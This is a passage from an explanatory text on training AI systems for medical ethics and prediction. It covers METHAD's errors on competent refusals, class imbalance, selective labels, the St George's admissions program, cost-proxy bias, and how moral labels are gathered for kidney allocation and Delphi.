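METHAD's way of representing autonomy probably made this harder. In the invented map above, the refusal node is 0 for every patient who has not competently refused, so a learner could raise its weight to fit a handful of refusals without changing any other answer. METHAD's autonomy node combines several facts, including capacity and age, and the same weights apply to every case that involves the patient's wishes. A change that helped with competent refusals could worsen the answers for children or for patients with impaired capacity, and there were many more of those cases.

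### Counting a rare case more heavily

The problem is an example of class imbalance, in which one kind of case is so rare that a learner can ignore it and still score well. Suppose a hospital has correctly labelled records of 100 patients who needed a life-saving treatment, five of whom competently refused it. A learner that ignores consent recommends treatment for all 100, so it scores 95% but gets every refusal wrong. If the system is then used at a clinic where 20% of patients refuse, its error rate there will be 20%.

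The learner might have had a better option. Suppose another policy withholds treatment at any sign of reluctance. This policy respects all five refusals but wrongly withholds treatment from eight of the other 95 patients, because those eight show reluctance but are too confused to decide. On the hospital's records, it makes eight errors while treating everybody makes five, so the learner selects the policy of treating everybody. At the clinic, withholding treatment at any sign of reluctance would be wrong in only 6.7% of cases.

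Importance weighting corrects for the difference between the two mixes. Let $p_k$ be the share of cases of type $k$ in the examples, $q_k$ its share in actual use, and $L_k$ the policy's error rate on that type. The error in actual use is

$$\sum_k q_k L_k \;=\; \sum_k p_k \left(\frac{q_k}{p_k}\right) L_k$$

The right-hand side is an average over the examples, with each case multiplied by $q_k/p_k$. In this example the weights are

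$$w_{\text{refusal}} = \frac{0.20}{0.05} = 4, \qquad w_{\text{other}} = \frac{0.80}{0.95} \approx 0.84$$

At the clinic, treating everybody now has an error rate of 5 × 4 = 20 points out of 100, while withholding treatment at any sign of reluctance has an error rate of 8 × 0.84, or about 6.7. The learner chooses to withhold treatment at any sign of reluctance because that policy has the lower error rate there.

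The weights correct only the mix of cases. With the same weights, the learner would still select the policy that withholds treatment even if that policy wrongly withheld it from 23 of the 95 patients, any of whom might die as a result. The calculation also counts a needless death and a forced treatment as equal errors unless the hospital adds another weight.

### What the weights cannot repair

Calculating a weight requires knowing how common refusals will be at the clinic. If the clinic doesn't record refusals, its archive will give the wrong figure. The refusals in the sample must also resemble those the system will meet. If all five patients were Jehovah's Witnesses who refused blood, a weight of 4 increases the influence of those cases but adds no information about a patient who refuses an amputation.

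The weights also magnify labelling errors. If the hospital had recorded one of the five refusals as "treat", a policy that correctly honoured all five would receive a 4-point penalty for the mislabelled case. Weighting also adds no new cases, so every conclusion about refusals still rests on five people.

Weighting also fails if the records contain no information about consent, because the learner then can't tell patients who refuse from those who accept. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, it can only treat everybody or nobody. With weights of 4 and 0.84, treating everybody is still the better choice. If each refusal counted more than 19 times as much as any other case, the learner would switch to withholding treatment from all 100 patients.

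Reweighting is impossible when the sample contains no refusals, because the weight would be 0.20 divided by zero and there would be no case to apply it to. The formula for missing cases shows that this can happen even in a fairly large archive.

### Adding cases where autonomy decides

METHAD's designers addressed the refusals with data augmentation, which adds altered versions of existing examples to the training set. They had already used it to improve accuracy, changing one value at a time so that the system could tell which factors mattered. They now added variants in which autonomy is the deciding factor. For example, a patient might accept a life-saving operation in one case and refuse it in the variant. The benefits and risks are identical but the labels are opposite, so the system cannot explain the difference by giving beneficence more or less weight. The original collection had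 few such contrasts.

Copying a refusal adds no new information. In the invented hospital, making each refusal count 4.75 times as much as any other case would have the same effect as the weights of 4 and 0.84. Variants can show the learner new combinations of facts, but somebody has to make a moral judgement about each one, because changing one fact in an ethical dilemma may reverse the right answer. By contrast, someone who trains a system to recognise tumours can turn an image upside down and keep its label, because this doesn't change whether it shows a tumour.

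It is therefore debatable whether METHAD learned the norm about refusals. The team already knew that a competent refusal should prevail, and when METHAD's recommendations departed from this norm, they added variant cases to correct them. The evidence for the norm came from the ethicists, who in a sense wrote the norm into the system through the data. MedEthEx's designers did much the same when they chose an antibiotic case to show that a fully autonomous refusal prevails.

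But a norm taught through examples is weaker than a written rule. A rule against recommending any treatment that a competent patient refuses would apply to every combination of inputs. Adding variants to the examples only shifts the weights, which might still favour treatment if the benefit were larger than in any variant. The weights might also shift too far, so that METHAD deferred too much to the objections of a frightened patient with little capacity. When designers can state a norm this exactly, they have good reason to enforce it directly. Examples are more useful where the answer is a matter of degree, such as how far to follow the wishes of a patient whom METHAD's scale rates as "moderately capable".

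Meier and colleagues illustrate the corrected behaviour with a competent patient who refuses life-saving treatment. METHAD's output rises sharply at first because of the medical benefit, then falls as the refusal takes effect, and the final recommendation is not to intervene. This shows that the correction worked for a case like those they had added. A better test of whether METHAD had learned the norm would be a refusal unlike any of the variants, such as a refusal of dialysis if all the variants concerned blood.

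Variants also complicate the evaluation. If a case is in the test set and its variant is in the training set, METHAD has already been trained on most of the question. Meier and colleagues report shuffling the cases and stratifying them by type, but mention no rule that keeps variants of the same case together. Without such a rule, a test case with one variant has about a two in three chance of having it in the training set, and a test case with two variants has about an eight in nine chance of having at least one there. If the variant has the same label, the agreement measured in testing will tend to be too high. If the label is reversed, the pair is a demanding test, because METHAD's output must change with the one fact that changed. The published total of 69 cases may or may not include variants, so the size of any effect is unknown. Testers can avoid the problem by putting each case and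 all its variants in the same set.

Stratification doesn't solve this. It gives the test set the same share of each type as the whole collection, so a skewed mix stays skewed. In the invented hospital, a stratified test set would contain about 5% refusals, and a system that treated everybody would again score about 95%. Stratification also works only for types that somebody has defined. METHAD's category "refusal of treatment" may include patients with doubtful capacity or treatments of little value. A good result for the whole category can hide a poor one for competent refusals of life-saving treatment, so testers need to report results for that group separately.

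### Objections to METHAD

Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, reviewed 44 publications and listed five tools discussed in them. Only METHAD had been implemented, and only as a proof of concept. The other four, which mostly aim to predict what patients would want, were still proposals.

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, argue that METHAD's design favours intervention. They object that its scale has no neutral midpoint, and that METHAD in effect assesses outcomes twice while removing fairness. The lack of a midpoint can't explain the trouble with refusals, since it affects how people interpret an output, not how METHAD calculates it. The double assessment is a more plausible cause, because when a treatment offers a large benefit at little risk, beneficence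 and non-maleficence both count in favour of it and only autonomy can count against it.

Coin and Dubljević are developing a model that evaluates the agent, the deed and the consequences separately. They would at first let a system decide only when the three evaluations are all positive or all negative. A competent patient's refusal of life-saving treatment would probably not qualify, because respecting the decision is right but results in the patient's death. Leaving such cases to people would avoid METHAD's error.

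Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) argue in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* that a system trained only on the verdicts of ethics committees can at best match the committees. Systems that detect lung cancer can outperform radiologists because the training data include early scans where radiologists saw nothing but later tests found cancer, whereas ethics has no later test of this kind. They suggest combining verdicts from many committees to reduce the influence of any one committee's mistakes.

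They also describe the training cases as rather obvious, and doubt that the patterns in them extend to hard cases. Their example is a child who faces three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. METHAD's record partly supports this doubt, because a competent patient's refusal of treatment is an easy case by their standard and METHAD still got it wrong. They see more promise in METHAD's openness. A committee can see how much weight it gave each principle, and has to explain why if it would weigh them differently.

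Meier and colleagues replied to the commentaries later in 2022, in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?*. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they divided the criticism into objections to how they had developed METHAD and the broader question of whether anyone should use such systems. They had already conceded several of the points in their original article. There they wrote that METHAD was meant to replicate committees' recommendations, which they did not regard as objectively right. They also called for hundreds more cases and ruled out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future.

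In 2026, Meier still gave METHAD's accuracy on unseen cases as 75%, which he considered far too low for clinical use. He compared it with ChatGPT, which was not designed for medical ethics, and concluded that ChatGPT had failed on the same kind of case. He based this on a 2023 reply about a woman in labour who refused a caesarean section. In his reading, the reply treated overriding her for her own sake as ethically equivalent to overriding her to save the baby. This is an inference from one answer about a different dilemma, and Meier warns that later models may not share the faults of earlier ones. A shortage of examples is also a less likely explanation for ChatGPT's failure, since its training data probably included many discussions of Jehovah's Witnesses and blood. For now, Meier advises using both kinds of system for teaching and leaving real decisions to people.

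## How selective records bias what is learned

METHAD's designers could see which cases their collection lacked, and they wrote new ones. A hospital that trains a system on its own archive usually can't see what is missing, because a case enters the archive only after someone has sought help, someone has ordered a test and someone has typed a note. This process, called selection, determines which cases, outcomes or judgements enter the record. It can make the system wrong about a whole group of patients, even when the archive is large and contains no clerical errors.

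### From the clinic to the label

Suppose an emergency department wants to predict which patients have a blocked coronary artery, the usual meaning of "heart attack". Many of these patients have chest pain, but some have only nausea, weakness or shortness of breath. A woman who has a blockage and feels only nausea can drop out of the data at four points:

1. **Reaching care.** Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, list obstacles that affect even insured patients, including transport, work, child care and distrust of the health system. If she stays at home, the hospital has no record of her.
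2. **Testing or referral.** Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that doctors give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. A doctor who suspects acid reflux may not order a test.
3. **Writing it down.** The hospital data in that study include only the symptom that the triage nurse judged most important, so a second symptom is lost. Clinicians' wording can vary too. At one American medical centre, they were more likely to use negative terms such as "noncompliant" about Black patients than about White patients.
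4. **Choosing the label.** If the label is the result of the test, she has none. If the developers treat every untested patient as healthy, she becomes an example of a patient without a blockage.

The losses at each point multiply. If 3.5% of the patients with a condition drop out at each of the first three points, 90% remain, whereas only 59% remain if 16% drop out each time. A modest difference between two groups at each point can therefore become a large one by the time someone trains a model.

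### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when a person's decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. In an example from *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), a bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come back for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists published medical examples in laboratory testing and diagnosis.

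Let $Y = 1$ if a patient has the condition, let $X$ be the recorded facts about the patient, and let $R = 1$ if the record contains the outcome. The hospital wants to know $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, but a model trained on observed outcomes estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, R=1)$. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, this changes the question. If the condition is a blockage, the model estimates how likely it is among patients whom a doctor already thought worth testing, rather than among all patients with the same recorded facts.

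The rate among all patients with the same recorded facts is an average over those with and without a recorded outcome:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X) = P(R{=}1 \mid X)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid X, R{=}1) + P(R{=}0 \mid X)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid X, R{=}0)$$

Subtracting this from the model's estimate gives the error due to selection:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X, R{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid X) = P(R{=}0 \mid X)\Big[P(Y{=}1 \mid X, R{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid X, R{=}0)\Big]$$

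The error is zero if every patient has a recorded outcome, or if patients with the same recorded facts have the same risk whether or not anyone tested them. The second condition often fails, because doctors also act on things that aren't in the data, such as how ill a patient looks.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blockage in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to treatment, which the study counts as a positive result. Known positives therefore make up about 0.4% of visits. The overall rate would be 0.4% if every untested patient would have tested negative, and 97.5% if every one would have tested positive. The second figure is implausible, but the test results alone cannot rule it out.

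*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what can be learned about how accurate and fair an algorithm could be when outcomes are recorded for only some cases. If the decision-maker used unrecorded information, the paper derives only a range of possible answers. A single answer requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, whether an outcome was recorded is unrelated to the outcome itself, and that every kind of case has some chance of a recorded outcome.

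### What happened to the untested patients

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict the result of a test from what doctors could have known at the start of the visit. Doctors had tested only 38.3% of the patients the model put in its highest-risk group. This might mean they were missing heart attacks, or that they had information the model didn't.

The model's predictions could not be taken at face value. They implied 2,738 more positive tests among high-risk untested patients, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered implausible because the records contained only 266 positive tests. When they added data from electrocardiograms, which doctors see but most research datasets lack, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one.

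They therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of a serious cardiac event in that period exceeds 2%. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1%, but in the group with the highest predicted risk it was 15.6%, and 3.3% of that group died. Some patients in this group might have been too frail to treat, but many had not even had an electrocardiogram, a cheap test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble.

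Differences between shifts provided further evidence, since some teams test more than others and patients don't choose which team is on duty. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 32% less likely to die over the following year, a drop of 2.5 percentage points. For patients as a whole, the extra testing had no statistically significant effect on health. Doctors also tested many people who had little to gain, and 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life saved.

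A system trained to imitate these doctors' test orders would learn both errors. A system trained only on test results would avoid copying the orders, but would overestimate the risk of many untested patients. The follow-up made it possible to tell where the doctors had been right, but it was also incomplete. Apart from deaths, the hospital recorded an event only if the patient returned to the same health system, so the true event rates may be higher.

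Outcomes can mislead for another reason, which *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls intervention effects. A decision can change the outcome as well as determine whether anyone sees it. If a doctor treats a blockage in time and the patient recovers, the patient's record contains no later cardiac event. A model trained with later events as its label may then classify similar patients as low risk and not in need of treatment.

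### A perfect copy of an incomplete record

Developers often assume that patients who were not referred did not need a referral, so the record has no visible gaps. Suppose a hospital serves two groups of 1,000 patients, and 30% of each group need a specialist. Clinicians refer 90% of the patients in need in group A and 60% in group B, and they never refer anyone who doesn't need it.

| | Group A | Group B |
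|---|---|---|
| Patients in need | 300 | 300 |
| Referred, so labelled "need" | 270 | 180 |
| In need but labelled "no need" | 30 | 120 |
| Recorded rate of need | 27% | 18% |

The hospital trains a system to predict these labels. Suppose the records are detailed enough for the system to reproduce every referral decision. It scores 100%, even on records kept back for testing, because the same clinicians labelled those records too. Measured against actual need, it classifies 1,850 of the 2,000 patients correctly, or 92.5%. It misses 10% of group A's patients in need and 40% of group B's.

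Dropping the patients without a referral would not help. Everyone left in the data would need a specialist, so a learner trained on it would predict that every patient needs one.

A manager who trusted the recorded rates would think group B was healthier. If she divided clinic places in proportion to recorded need, group A would get 60% of the places and group B 40%, although their needs are the same.

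The system's decisions then become the next training set. If the system replaces the clinicians and makes the same decisions, next year's record again shows 27% and 18%. The gap hasn't grown, but the hospital now has two years of data that appear to confirm it.

The gap can also grow. Suppose clinicians examine only the patients whom the system flags, and again refer 90% of those in group A and 60% of those in group B, because letters go unanswered or appointments lapse. The hospital retrains the system on the new referrals each year:

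| | Recorded need, A | Recorded need, B | Needy patients missed, A | Needy patients missed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 27.0% | 18.0% | 10% | 40% |
| After the first system | 24.3% | 10.8% | 19% | 64% |
| After the second system | 21.9% | 6.5% | 27% | 78% |

This is a feedback loop. The calculation assumes that the same share of patients drops out each year, regardless of why others dropped out before them. If clinicians always overlooked the same kind of patient, the system would already have left those patients out, and the gap would stay at its first-year size. Clinicians can interrupt the loop by examining some patients the system didn't flag, since their referrals would add cases the system had missed.

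### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 2,000 applications a year, and staff graded the forms to decide whom to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, analysed how they chose and wrote a program to do the same. He wanted to save work, and some hoped the program would also make selection more consistent. In their editorial *A blot on the profession*, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report that he modified the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

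The selectors had been marking down women and applicants from ethnic minorities, so the program did too. The application form had no question about race, but the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Up to 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. The correlation with the panel's decisions measured how well Franglen had copied the panel's judgements, including its prejudices.

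Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in November 1986. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking an administrator to change the sex and ethnicity entered for one applicant. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which earned an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The administrator had raised concerns in 1984, and his manager had told him to keep the matter confidential.

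Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. According to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament's *St. George's medical school*, the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its admissions procedures. It also offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

The school's other records would not easily have exposed the problem. Rejected applicants never sat its examinations, so it had no results to show that the panel had undervalued them. Comparison with other schools would have been reassuring, because 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. As Lowry and Macpherson point out, such figures mean little unless the share among applicants is also known, and nobody collected it. Leaving race off the application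 form had not prevented the discrimination but had made it harder to measure, and the commission recommended adding a question about racial origin.

### Cost in place of need

The label at St George's was a human judgement, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm whose label was a sum of money, which seems more objective. Many American health systems use such algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which are meant for people with complex health needs and offer extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. Insurance claims don't record how much care a person needs, so the manufacturer trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs. Cost was a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters.

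The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

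The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. The bias arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced this difference more closely.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

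Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model was somewhat worse at predicting spending, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. Whether that loss matters depends on what the programme is for. The researchers accept that predicting costs is reasonable if the aim is to save money, but they note that these programmes mainly prevent acute crises and do not reduce costs overall.

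Human review did little to correct the bias. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider patients with scores above the 55th percentile for the programme, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%.

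The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Hofmann (2025) reports 84% in *Biases in AI*.

Even this label depends on earlier selection. A chronic condition counts only if a clinician has diagnosed it, so someone who never sees a doctor has low costs and few recorded conditions. Blood tests measure illness more directly, but results exist only for people who had a test ordered.

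### Which repair works for which fault

More data helps when there are too few cases, and importance weighting helps when the mix of cases is wrong. Neither would help the invented hospital, because the 120 patients in group B whom clinicians missed would still be labelled "no need".

A better label works when the hospital has recorded something closer to what matters for every patient, as was the case with the care-management algorithm. The hypothetical hospital has recorded only referrals, so it would need to assess patients' needs separately.

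It could start with a random sample of the patients whom clinicians did not refer. In group A, 30 of these 730 patients are in need, or 4.1%. In group B it is 120 of 820, or 14.6%. Examining 100 patients from each group would turn up about four in group A and 15 in group B. Adding the missing part to the recorded rate for group B gives its true rate of need:

$$0.18 + 0.82 \times 0.146 \approx 0.30$$

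A sample this small could reveal the disparity, but 15 missed patients might be too few to teach a system to recognise others like them. The estimate also depends on reaching the people in the sample. If those who couldn't get to the clinic the first time also miss the follow-up, the hospital will underestimate need again.

When nobody can collect the missing outcomes, comparing decision-makers can provide some of the missing information. If two doctors see similar patients but one refers more readily, the additional referrals show what happens to some patients the stricter doctor would not have referred. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's comparison of shifts relied on a similar idea. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out when such differences are enough to determine a model's error rate exactly, and considers the necessary assumptions too strong.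 Comparing doctors also provides no information about the outcomes of patients whom every doctor turns away.

Another approach uses experts' agreement to fill in the missing labels. If experienced staff would almost all dismiss a certain kind of case, the method assumes that they are right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this in simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where an outcome is known only if staff decide to look into a call. The method performed best in every simulation except the one designed to represent the conditions in which it fails. It is risky for a hospital that suspects its staff share a prejudice, because the selectors at St George's could have agreed and still been wrong.

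Evidence that bias can be reduced in more recent clinical systems is encouraging but limited. Hofmann cites a systematic review of models based on electronic health records, in which 80% of the studies that tried to reduce bias reported better performance afterwards. Bias was unchanged in 13.3%, and in 6.7% the result depended on the measure. These percentages could come from as few as 15 studies. He also describes an algorithm that outlines the heart in MRI scans. Training it by patient group substantially reduced bias but made it impractical.

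The EU AI Act will require developers to look for some of these faults. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose, and developers must examine the data for bias and gaps. For AI in medical devices that need third-party assessment, a 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 August 2028. The invented hospital's records would pass a check that only counted the patients in each group, so developers would also have to examine how each patient got the label.

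## Whose moral judgements the examples record

The label on an ethical case is always somebody's judgement. A hospital can check its referral records by examining patients again, but no later test shows whether a doctor was right to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. Anyone who collects ethical labels is therefore sampling the people who judge as well as the cases, and those people can be just as unrepresentative.

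### Where the labels come from

| Source | Who is missing | What the judge sees of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | People who never take their dispute to court | What the parties file, sometimes within an hour |
| Ethics committees | Patients whose doctors never ask for advice, and much of the local public | A summary by hospital staff, discussed in a short meeting |
| Professional ethicists | Everyone outside the profession | A written case with the relevant features already picked out |
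| Public surveys | People who don't respond | A few lines of description |
| Crowd workers | People who don't do small paid tasks online | A sentence or a list of features |
| Patients | Those who have died or are too ill to answer | Their own illness in detail, but little about others who need the same treatment |

METHAD's designers preferred committee cases to court judgments, but committees have weaknesses too. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) write in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that members rarely have time to review all the relevant information. Some members may be heard more than others whose views are equally valid, and the group may fall into groupthink. A doctor deciding alone can be in a worse position. A transplant surgeon told them that after a 3 a.m. phone call he had a few minutes to choose who would get a kidney and no time to read the charts. A hospital archive would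 record that choice in the same way as one made after careful review.

The groups also disagree with one another. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on kidney allocation, in which nephrologists seem to put patients' health first and prefer to leave social factors to policymakers, whereas patients consider both medical and demographic facts relevant. Another study in the review found that ethicists, health professionals and the public preferred significantly different allocation policies. A developer may therefore get a different system from the same cases, depending on which group judges them.

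### Training only on agreed cases

One response is to use only cases on which the experts agree. Anderson and Anderson did this with GenEth, and they contend that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. They believe this leaves plenty to learn from, because ethicists agree about many particular cases and people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. When ethicists disagree, GenEth can help locate the dispute, because the ethicists' scores show whether they see different features in the case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently.

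Leaving disputed cases out of the training set removes the cases in which people want advice. Hospital staff seldom need an ethics adviser to tell them to give a safe, effective drug to a patient who has asked for it. The system will also still answer disputed cases, because it returns a recommendation for any input. To decline them, it would have to recognise them, but its training set contained none. Developers could fix this by keeping those cases and labelling them "disputed".

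The policy can inflate test results. Suppose ethicists agree on 80 of 100 cases and the system matches them on 76 of those 80, scoring 95%. If half the cases that staff later bring to it are disputed, that score applies only to the other half. Tests of language models have a similar weakness. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the models' ethical competence, and found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios.

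### What a majority vote hides

Developers who keep the disputed cases usually need one label for each, and a common way to get it is to let several judges vote. Suppose a patient wants to stop dialysis. In a large pool of judges, 60% think that her doctor should try to change her mind, and 40% think that the doctor should accept her decision. If five judges drawn at random vote on the case, the probability that the majority view wins is

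$$\binom{5}{3}(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

Nearly a third of such panels would return the minority's answer. A panel of 25 would return the majority's answer about 85% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98%. Whatever the panel's size, the label "try to change her mind" looks the same as one from a unanimous vote and doesn't record the 40% minority.

The 40% may also have something in common. Suppose a fifth of the judges have been on dialysis themselves, and all of them would accept the patient's decision, along with a quarter of the judges who have not. A random panel of five has a 33% chance of including nobody who has been on dialysis, and if it includes one or two, the other members can still outvote them. The people who know most about the treatment would have no visible effect on many of the labels.

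### Who should get a kidney

Kidney exchanges are a well-studied example of how votes like these can become an algorithm's priorities. In an exchange, patients who are incompatible with their willing donors swap donors, and an algorithm searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie, and Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public how to break the ties.

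The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which features of a patient ought to count. Age was mentioned most often, 80 times, though the instructions had given it as an example. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These features give eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. Participants took seven minutes on average to complete the survey, or at most 15 seconds a pair.

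The researchers converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest. If patients $i$ and $j$ have scores $p_i$ and $p_j$, the probability that a random participant chooses $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 1, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer got 0.003. In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm found a match for about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. When it used them, it matched patients with the highest score nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of the effect was on patients in pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

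The published scores also show how a minority's judgement can have no effect on a decision. An otherwise healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.070. The model therefore estimates that about 60% of participants would choose the younger patient (0.103/(0.103 + 0.070)). When tied sets of swaps differ only in which of these two patients they include, the algorithm always chooses the set with the younger one. Freedman and colleagues found that the ranking of patients affected the results but the size of the gaps between scores hardly did, so a narrow majority has about as much effect as an overwhelming one.

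They do not recommend using these scores in a real exchange. The participants may not represent the general population, and nobody had told them the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. A real scheme would also need to involve patients, donors and surgeons.

### Asking the same person again

Freedman and colleagues put each pair to a participant only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answers when asked again. Participants made 60 kidney allocation choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The larger of the two studies analysed the answers of 52 people, who saw each of the six choices twice per session.

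On the three easy choices, participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time. On the three disputed choices they did so 86–88% of the time, and only five of the 52 were consistent on all six. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds instead of 6). They were less consistent when the weights they seemed to give each feature scored the two patients similarly. Some may have been indifferent between the two, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients waiting for the kidney are not indifferent to who gets it.

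Most people had real leanings. On a choice that split participants 53 to 47, they gave their own more common answer 86% of the time. Someone answering by coin toss 20 times would do so about 59% of the time on average. The near-even split therefore came mainly from disagreement between people, and asking each of them again would not remove it.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person chose the same patient in about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people did so in 73%. This small difference probably understates how consistent people are, because each single-session model had far fewer answers to learn from than the models that compared different people. Even when a fixed artificial rule generated the answers, models of different sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

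Unstable answers are a problem for training because they are also the most useful ones. A person's answers to close calls reveal much more about where their decision changes than their answers to easy cases do. Asking each question several times helps. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time and each lapse is independent, the most common of three answers would match it about 95% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues advise against basing important policies on surveys that never check whether people change their minds. Their samples were small and mostly American, and participants had no stake in the outcome.

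### Reasons that simple models miss

A model can learn the wrong judgements from stable answers if it assumes the wrong kind of reasoning. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation and asked them to explain their choices. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight per feature cannot represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Four counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

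A model that gives every child equal weight can misrepresent a person's preferences. Suppose somebody prefers a patient with one child to a childless patient who would gain five more years of life, but treats three children the same as one. When fitted to the first preference, the model will give one child more weight than five years of life, and two extra children more weight still. It will therefore rank a parent of three above a parent of one who would live five years longer, although the person would choose the parent of one.

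People can also reach the same answer for different reasons. Some interviewees considered past drinking because it might predict how well a patient would look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. If the patient has since stopped drinking, only the first group has a reason to change its answer. A label that records only the chosen patient doesn't show which reason an interviewee had.

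Four interviewees changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgements. Twenty interviews are too few to estimate how common any of this is, and people's accounts of their own reasoning may be inaccurate. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe that people seem better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much weight they give each one. Still, the interviews suggest that a learner should allow for thresholds and for differences between people. They also give little support for leaving the decision to a machine. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

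### Delphi and its critics

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to everyday morality on a much larger scale. They trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgements, mostly by educated white crowd workers in the United States. A user describes a situation, and Delphi returns a short verdict. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

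On situations not seen in training, Delphi matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model since replaced by newer ones, matched 79.5%. These figures measure how closely each system reproduces the workers' judgements, just as the correlation at St George's measured how closely the admissions program reproduced those of the selection panel. GPT-4's lower score doesn't by itself show that its answers were morally worse.

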